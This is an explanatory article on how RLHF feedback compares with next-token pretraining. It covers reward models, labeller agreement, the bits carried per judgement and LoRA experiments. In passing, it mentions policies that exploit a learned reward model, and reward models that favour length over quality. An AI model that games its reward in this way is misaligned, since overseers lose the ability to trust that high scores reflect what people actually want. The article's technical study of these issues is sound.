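# Feedback in RLHF and in next-token pretraining: how informative each is, and why preference-based training is unstable

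## Two ways to train a language model: predicting text and being judged

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It can write sentences or whole documents by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating.

The models behind chat assistants get their behaviour from two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model predicts existing text one token at a time. Later, people compare answers the model has written, and further training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. The best-known way to train on these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pretraining gives the model a target at every token, while RLHF gives it roughly one judgement per answer, yet RLHF has a reputation for changing behaviour more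 precisely.

A single prompt is enough to show how the stages differ: "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old."

### Predicting the next token

For pretraining, developers collect text from the web, books, code and other documents. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on RLHF, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. At each position in this text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss, which training tries to make small, is

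$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the text reads "the astronauts walked on the moon" and the model gave "moon" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. Had the model given it 0.01, it would add 4.6. Each update shifts the parameters a little so that the actual tokens become more probable.

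A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text and may or may not answer a question. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, expected that GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, might follow the moon-landing prompt by explaining the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. This is a reasonable guess about how a webpage would continue, since a request for one explanation could well appear in a list of such requests, but it is no use to a child. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The gap has probably narrowed since then. Lambert notes that base models have become more flexible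 as developers improve the data mixtures and add further training towards the end of pretraining.

### Imitating chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Somebody writes a good answer to the moon-landing prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

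After SFT the model reliably answers, but the loss at each position depends only on the probability of the token the writer chose. Suppose that token is "rocket" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is the same whether most of the remaining probability goes to "spaceship" or to "relativity", even though "relativity" would be a much worse choice for the six-year-old.

### Comparing answers and training on the comparisons

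RLHF starts from the SFT model and has it write several answers to the same prompt. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares two answers that explain the moon landing to a child. One opens with "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969", and the other with "People built a special rocket to go to the moon". Both are on topic and true. A labeller who considers the child's age would presumably choose the second, and that choice is the human feedback. In the InstructGPT project, labellers ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

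People cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so the next step is to train a second model, called a reward model, on the comparisons. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by removing its last layer and having it output a single number. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. The reward model can then score moon-landing answers that no labeller has seen.

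In the last step, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model gives the finished answer a single score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The InstructGPT answer to the moon-landing prompt that Axios printed begins, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

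Details of this recipe have changed a good deal, but developers still use comparisons of two answers to one prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, as using around a million SFT examples, then around a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model. Other language models now supply much of the feedback that human labellers once gave.

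### Some terms

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

Data is on-policy if it comes from the current policy and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, including an older version of the same model. Web text and labellers' demonstrations are therefore off-policy, while the rollouts that the reward model scores are on-policy, or nearly so. The comparisons used to train the reward model fall in between. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of them from their SFT models and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, normally uses a fixed, off-policy set of pairs.

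Whether a model trains on its own text (on-policy) is separate from how dense the feedback is. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* classes SFT as off-policy with dense feedback and reinforcement learning as on-policy with sparse feedback. The paper's method combines on-policy text with dense feedback, because a teacher model grades the tokens the student writes. An advantage of RLHF over SFT could therefore come from the judgements or from training on the model's own text.

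KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answering a prompt $x$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers $y$ sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes $y$ than the reference model does. If the reference model gives only the Apollo answer and the rocket answer, each half of the time, and training moves the policy to 90 per cent rocket and 10 per cent Apollo, the divergence is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits (the units for natural and base-2 logarithms). RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, so that training maximises the policy's average reward minus a multiple of this divergence. The reference is usually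 the SFT model. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those that labellers compared.

Some tasks need no stand-in because they have a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. The same algorithms work with verifiable rewards, and much of the careful measurement of reinforcement learning on language models uses them. Human preferences are less clear-cut. The answer to a sum is right or wrong, whereas the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. A result from mathematics may therefore carry over to RLHF, but researchers need to show that it does.

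### What "rich feedback" can mean

Lambert describes what each training stage changes in the model, based on intuition from practice rather than measurement. Pretraining builds world knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, and often specific sequences of tokens. Preference training modifies answers as a whole. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on questions that have checkable answers, and this can extend to more complex tasks. Lambert writes that training with reinforcement learning gives the model "richer, response-level, contrastive feedback". By "contrastive" he means that the loss comes from comparing two or more examples, so the model gets evidence about which answers to avoid as well as which to give.

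"Richer" can refer to at least three properties of a training signal, and a signal can have one without the others. The word sounds odd here because RLHF collects a few tens of thousands of rankings, while the pretraining before it has trillions of targets.

| Training | Text the model trains on | Feedback | Covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Existing documents | The actual next token | One token |
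| SFT | Chosen example answers | The actual next token | One token |
| RLHF | The policy's own rollouts | Score from a reward model | A whole answer |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The policy's own rollouts | Result of a check | A whole answer |

Pretraining provides much more information than preference comparisons do. Each comparison shows only which of two answers was preferred, while each position in the pretraining text shows which of many thousands of possible tokens came next, and there are trillions of positions.

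Much of what a model learns from predicting text may have little to do with the behaviour developers want. A web page about Apollo 11 contains dates, names, spelling conventions and perhaps a navigation menu, and the next-token loss counts all of it in the same way. Hardly any of it bears on how to talk to a small child, which is what the labeller judges in choosing between the two moon-landing answers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about SFT and reinforcement learning. It argues that in reinforcement learning the sampled answers are mostly noise and all the useful information is in the reward. Because only the features that matter for the task vary with the reward, the irrelevant variation cancels out over many samples. A demonstration in SFT comes with no reward, so training can't tell its useful features from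 its accidental ones and has to absorb both. Morris and colleagues found that SFT had to change 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this argument. They tested this on mathematics problems with an exact check of the answer, so the result supports the argument for verifiable rewards but doesn't show whether it holds for human preferences.

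A human judgement can also be less relevant than it looks, because the labeller who picks the rocket answer doesn't give a reason. They may have preferred its short sentences, the astronauts' safe return, or just its friendlier tone. The reward model has to infer the reason from many other comparisons, and it can infer the wrong one.

The remaining property is whether the feedback concerns single tokens or whole answers. Whether an answer suits a six-year-old depends on the answer as a whole. Every word of the Apollo version is a plausible next word, and no particular token is the mistake. Next-token training also fits a distribution over whole texts, because the token losses for a document add up to the negative log-probability of the entire document. But it provides no judgment of whether one whole text is better than another. Raising the probability of a demonstration lowers the combined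 probability of all other texts, since probabilities sum to one, whereas comparing two of the model's own answers singles out the bad answers that it tends to write.

Pretraining provides much more information than RLHF, but RLHF's feedback may be more relevant and better reflect the quality of the whole answer. Early results are at least consistent with this. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the whole procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data that pretraining took, and suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The comparison with GPT-3 covers the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, so it doesn't show how much the judgements contributed. Not everyone would now describe post-training (the stages after pretraining)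 as only unlocking existing abilities. Lambert thinks that description fits light recipes best, and reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute used to train the strongest models.

This raises three questions. Why do a few judgements seem to change behaviour in a more targeted way than a vast number of next-token targets? Could pretraining do the same if developers wrote judgements into its text, or had the model generate and judge text during training? And why does preference-based training go wrong so easily? Policies can exploit the reward model, reinforcement learning runs can collapse, and DPO losses can improve while good answers become less likely.

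## How human comparisons become a reward score

A labeller picks the rocket answer over the Apollo answer, and the reward model learns to score answers from many such choices.

### Collecting comparisons

Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that comparisons work well as feedback because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Labellers often record their choice on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties, but Anthropic reduced each rating to A or B before training its reward model.

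The "chosen" label marks only the better of two answers, and both may be wrong or both may be fine. For some prompts, developers can build the pair without a labeller. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the first-letter requirement and once without it, and the poem that meets the requirement becomes the chosen answer.

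### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An answer with three times the strength of its rival should win three comparisons in four. Reward models output the logarithm of the strength, $r = \log p$, which can be any number, positive or negative. Substituting $p = e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

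$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rocket answer scores 1.5 and the Apollo answer 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that labellers will choose the rocket answer 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 2 predicts 88 per cent.

Training minimises the log loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

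Like the next-token loss, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

| Score gap in favour of A | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and the size of the push equals the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. When the rocket answer scores 1 point above the Apollo answer, a vote for the rocket answer widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a vote for the Apollo answer narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 of every 100 labellers choose the rocket answer, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The fitted gap is therefore the logarithm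 of the odds that labellers choose the rocket answer.

The formula also predicts preferences between answers that nobody compared. If the rocket answer scores 1 point higher than the Apollo answer, and the Apollo answer scores 1 point higher than a lecture on relativity, then the rocket answer scores 2 points higher than the lecture and should be preferred 88 per cent of the time.

### Putting a score on a language model

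A language model turns the text it has read so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces the final layer with a much smaller one, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the answer's last token. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started this layer with random weights, so its first scores were meaningless. The network scores the two answers in a comparison separately, and only the loss function combines their scores.

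Comparisons from the same ranking overlap. When an InstructGPT labeller ranked nine answers, each answer appeared in eight of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together stopped the overfitting.

### What the labels leave undetermined

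Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. Scores of 101 and 100 for the two moon-landing answers fit the labels exactly as well as 1 and 0. Because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can be different for every prompt. If a moon-landing answer scores 3 and a goldfish poem scores 2, the labels therefore don't imply that the moon-landing answer is better.

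Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. This sets one constant for all the scores, but the constant for each prompt is still arbitrary. That does little harm when training compares several answers to the same prompt, because the constant cancels.

### What one number leaves out

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably labellers choose one over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If two answers are identical apart from a spelling mistake, almost everyone will pick the clean one, and the gap will be large. If labellers split 73 to 27 over whether a piece of medical advice is dangerous, the gap will be 1, even though much more is at stake.

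A comparison also omits the labeller's reasons, so the reward model can learn to reward a feature that tends to accompany good answers rather than what makes them good. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having labellers make small edits that improved summaries of Reddit posts. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, close to the 84.1 per cent of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But the model partly rewarded length instead of quality. When the edit made the summary shorter, it scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

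In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Very early in training, their model picked the winner 82 per cent of the time when it was the longer answer, but only 57 per cent of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter winner then rose slowly as training went on. A reward model trained on little data could easily stop while it still relies mostly on length. The later section on optimising a learned reward covers what a policy does with such an error.

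The score also hides disagreement between groups. Suppose half the labellers are parents, who choose the rocket answer 90 per cent of the time, and half are teachers writing a quiz, who choose the Apollo answer 90 per cent of the time. The pooled choices split evenly, so the gap between the two scores is 0, as it would be if everyone found the answers equally good. If parents make up 70 per cent of the labellers, the rocket answer wins 66 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score for teachers as well. The reward model can score the answers differently for each group only if the prompt contains something that distinguishes parents from teachers.

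Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. For example, a comic strip could be added as a third answer and ranked by three equally large groups. The first group ranks the answers rocket, Apollo, comic. The second ranks them Apollo, comic, rocket, and the third comic, rocket, Apollo. Rocket then beats Apollo by two to one, Apollo beats the comic by two to one, and the comic beats rocket by two to one. To match these results, rocket would have to score higher than Apollo, Apollo higher than the comic, and the comic higher than rocket, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices best by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50 per cent for comparisons that actually split 67 to 33. Everyone in this example is consistent, but a single person can also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different grounds. How often real labellers produce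 cycles has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

### How much labellers agree

Early RLHF projects at OpenAI measured how often people agreed when comparing the same outputs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time. In the earlier summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 per cent of the time. Carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement, because even the researchers, who had defined the task, disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

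In a previous project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. To reach this level of agreement, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. Such training reduces noise, but it may do so partly by teaching labellers to share the researchers' taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

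Disagreement between labellers limits a reward model's measured accuracy, because each test label is one person's choice. Suppose two labellers agree on 73 per cent of pairs. If all pairs were equally contentious, each labeller would side with the majority 84 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect reward model would match 84 per cent of the labels. If labellers were instead unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match only 73 per cent.

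The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4 ± 0.4 per cent of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on. Depending on how disagreement among the labellers was distributed, this was either close to the highest possible accuracy or more than ten points below it. For labellers whose data the researchers had held back, accuracy fell slightly, to 69.6 ± 0.9 per cent. The small drop suggests that the labellers had similar tastes, but OpenAI had picked them all with a screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

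### Accuracy on a benchmark

Benchmarks can mostly avoid this ceiling by using answers that are wrong for reasons other than taste. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. If a prompt includes the instruction "Answer without the letter u", for example, a short program can check which answers comply.

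Among the models that Malik and colleagues list, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored highest, averaging 84.1 per cent over six areas. It scored 98.4 per cent at spotting answers that strayed from the question and 96.7 per cent on safety, but 77.6 per cent on mathematics and 66.3 per cent on precise instructions, a score no other leading model beat. These figures aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4 per cent, because the task differs and the labels are much cleaner.

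One area of the benchmark tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score all seven colours above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between any two right ones. Otherwise, a model trained by reinforcement learning would gain more reward from always saying "red" than from avoiding mistakes.

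A reward model's benchmark score is a better guide to how well it picks the best of several answers than to how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests, and the quality of the choices correlated closely with the benchmark scores (0.87). They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reasonably good reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies of similar quality. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score. This happened even when developers had fine-tuned the two starting models separately from the same Llama base model.

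### Why a few comparisons go a long way

The reward model starts from a language model whose hidden states already carry a great deal of information about the text. It needs this start because tens of thousands of comparisons couldn't teach a network to read English, let alone to recognise a factual error. The comparisons mainly have to establish which features in the hidden states go with the answers labellers prefer.

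Measurements fit this explanation fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the size of the model added about 1.8. The reward models also worked on text unlike their training data. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts matched labellers' preferences on 66.5 per cent of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9 per cent rate at which labellers agreed with each other. It scored the original summary above a version with the participants' roles swapped 97.2 per cent of the time. This evidence is indirect, because every reward model in the study began as a trained language model and a larger network has more capacity as well as better representations.

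Specific abilities also seem to carry over from the base model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size on mathematics questions. The comparisons used for training made no clear difference to performance on those questions.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of far more data by training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. The loss fell steadily on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written ones that miss the point. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving with more data, while the smallest didn't improve on any test. But on tests of people's or GPT-4's overall preferences, more data brought no steady improvement at any size. The researchers suspect that style is part of the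 cause, because their models came to give length less weight while some of the judges still preferred longer answers. After correcting for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but extra training still didn't help. Another possible reason is that StackExchange voters and the people who compare chatbots want different things.

The large run helped most when the later training used few comparisons. With about 7,000 comparisons, starting from the StackExchange model raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging code from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent. With 800,000, it raised accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent.

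### Values that come with the base model

If the reward model gets its knowledge of language from pretraining, it may also get value biases there. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to forms of "Freedom".

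Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, the models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the token probabilities of the pretrained models, before any instruction or preference training.

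They then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start, shrank over the first third of training and then leveled off. The Llama and Gemma models became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Another team's pair of reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings.

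Most of these measurements use one-word answers, and the labellers' comparisons of full answers give the reward model little direct guidance on how to score those. The effect could be smaller for whole paragraphs, though earlier tests with answers of up to nine tokens showed a similar pattern. The effect would also be hard to notice in normal use, because a reward model and a policy built from the same model start with the same leanings. Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning results give developers a good reason to build them that way.

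## How many bits each kind of feedback carries

The information in both kinds of feedback can be measured in bits. Pretraining has trillions of next-token targets and RLHF has tens of thousands of rankings, but these counts don't show how much information each kind provides.

### Bits and entropy

A message carries one bit if it settles which of two equally likely things happened, as the result of a fair coin toss does. Picking out one of eight equally likely things takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, an event that had probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so surprising events carry more than expected ones. Entropy is the average over everything that could happen:

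$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time, a tail carries 6.6 bits and a head only 0.014. Tails are so rare that the average is 0.08 bits per flip. The number of bits depends on what the receiver expected, so the same token can carry many bits to an untrained model and almost none to a trained one.

### Next tokens

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives them all about the same probability, so the next token carries about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). The next-token loss measures this information in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by 0.69. Seeing the token "moon" carries 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

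The number of bits a model gets from each token falls as pretraining goes on. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model that knows only how common each token is gets about 11 bits from the next one, and that a well-trained model gets about 3. At 3 bits each, the 5 to 50 trillion tokens of a modern pretraining run carry 15 to 150 trillion bits.

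The model can't learn anything useful from much of this information. For example, if a web page about Apollo 11 has a time stamp, the minutes are equally likely to be anything from 00 to 59. Even a perfect model gets 5.9 bits from reading them, but those bits don't help it predict any other page.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity that separates learnable structure from this kind of randomness. They add up the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

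$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the parameters before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ for the final parameters. Suppose a model has to predict the output of a cipher that moves every letter the same unknown number of places along the alphabet. The first encrypted letter carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, and reveals the shift. If the model learns the rule at once, every later letter takes zero bits to encode, and the excess description length is 4.7 bits however long the text is. If the encrypted letters were random instead, each would take 4.7 bits to encode both before and after training, so the excess would be zero and the model would learn nothing useful, even from millions of bits of data.

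*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a related result that uses the finished model's loss on the training data instead of on new examples. The number of bits needed to describe the trained parameters is at most the gap between the running loss and that final loss.

Nobody knows exactly how much of pretraining text is structure and how much is randomness, but a model's storage capacity puts a rough limit on how much it can keep. Ord takes GPT-4 to have about a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. He assumes about 30 bits per parameter, which gives 3 bits of storage per token and matches his estimate of what a token carries. But parameters seem to hold much less than that. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small language model on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so the model could predict them better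 than chance only by memorising them. When they trained all the weights, it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 would still hold around 4 trillion bits, but that is only about 0.4 bits per training token, so most of the 3 bits would not be stored.

### Comparisons

A labeller's choice between the rocket answer and the Apollo answer has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. It carries the full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If a reward model correctly predicts that labellers will choose the rocket answer 88 per cent of the time, the choice carries 0.53 bits on average.

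Noise lowers the amount further. Suppose one of two answers really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the labeller picks it 73 per cent of the time whichever it is. The information that the label gives about which answer is better is

$$1 - H(0.73) = 1 - 0.84 = 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

It would take at least six such labels to match the information in one clean comparison. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, but agreement isn't accuracy. If each label was right 84 per cent of the time, which fits that rate of agreement, it carried 0.37 bits.

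A ranking of several answers carries less than one bit per pair, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. Nine answers form 36 pairs but can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. A ranking of four carries at most 4.6. InstructGPT's 33,000 or so rankings therefore contained at most about 610,000 bits (under 80 kilobytes), even if every ranking had covered nine answers and no labeller had made a mistake. A modern pretraining run contains more than 20 million times as much, using Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token.

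### Passes and fails

A verifiable reward often has two values, pass and fail. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Success rate | Average bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
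| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

The last column assumes that each problem has a single right answer. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a pass carries 6.6 bits but a failure carries only 0.014, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. The average is just as low at a success rate of 99 per cent, because the problem is so easy that the policy is almost sure to pass.

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this relationship to argue that reinforcement learning has to start from a model that already succeeds fairly often. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as the usual scaling trends suggest, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four equal stretches of training. During the first three, a pass-or-fail result carries at most about 0.08 bits on average. Next-token training works well in those three stretches, because the lower the probability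 the model assigned to the right answer, the more it learns from seeing it.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts this point and uses it to explain mid-training, which is training on text that resembles the tasks later used for reinforcement learning. Mid-training raises the success rate enough to make passes and fails informative. It also reduces the number of bits reinforcement learning has to supply.

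### Bits per token of training

The figures so far are bits per judgement, but the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of tokens, and a policy may have to write many tokens to get one judgement. Ord's argument is about bits per token. He notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and that its May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. At no more than 1 bit per attempt, training on answers of that length yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 for pretraining.

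Longer tasks give less information per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes around a million tokens, so a single pass or fail gives it about a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates the overall drop in information per hour of training at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

This comparison is between upper limits, and Ord points out that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He adds that graded scores could carry more information than a pass or fail, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the wording of a hasty web comment usually isn't. His best guess is that reinforcement learning works anyway because it teaches narrow skills in depth. If so, models trained mainly this way should show fewer unexpected abilities outside the areas their developers chose. Ord doesn't test this hypothesis.

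The ratio is also smaller for ordinary chat answers. An answer about the moon landing might be 300 tokens long, so 1 bit per answer would be about 0.003 bits per token, roughly 900 times less than in pretraining.

### Why a judgement limits what an update can carry

John Schulman explains in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) why a policy update could carry only one bit of information even though it changes millions or billions of parameters.

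His argument concerns policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods compute the small parameter change that would make a rollout more probable, then multiply it by the rollout's advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than expected for its prompt. The resulting update makes the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

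The direction of the change has millions of components, but the program can compute it from the rollout and the current policy without knowing the reward. Only the advantage depends on the reward. If $G$ is the update and $R$ is the reward function that the policy has to discover, then

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

The left side, the mutual information, is the number of bits the update provides about the reward function, given everything earlier in training. If the advantage can take only $B$ distinguishable values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$. Schulman writes this limit as O(1) bits per episode, a fixed amount that doesn't grow with rollout length or model size. Supervised training, by contrast, can provide some information at every token.

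Schulman's main example is a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run provides at most 320,000 bits, which is probably a generous estimate. If each problem has one right answer, 32 attempts contain at most 32 different answers, and the results can only show which of them is right or that none is. These 33 possibilities amount to about 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for one pass through all the problems.

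### The rank-1 experiments

If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a small set of parameters should be able to hold it. Schulman tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so a square matrix with 4,096 rows and 16.8 million weights gets just 8,192 trainable numbers. For the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million.

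The experiments rewarded correct answers on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. Learning rates affect adapters and full models differently, so Schulman tried a range for each and compared the best results. The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. Larger experiments on a Qwen model with harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for full training and for adapters of different sizes. In both cases the models began to write longer solutions and go back over their own work.

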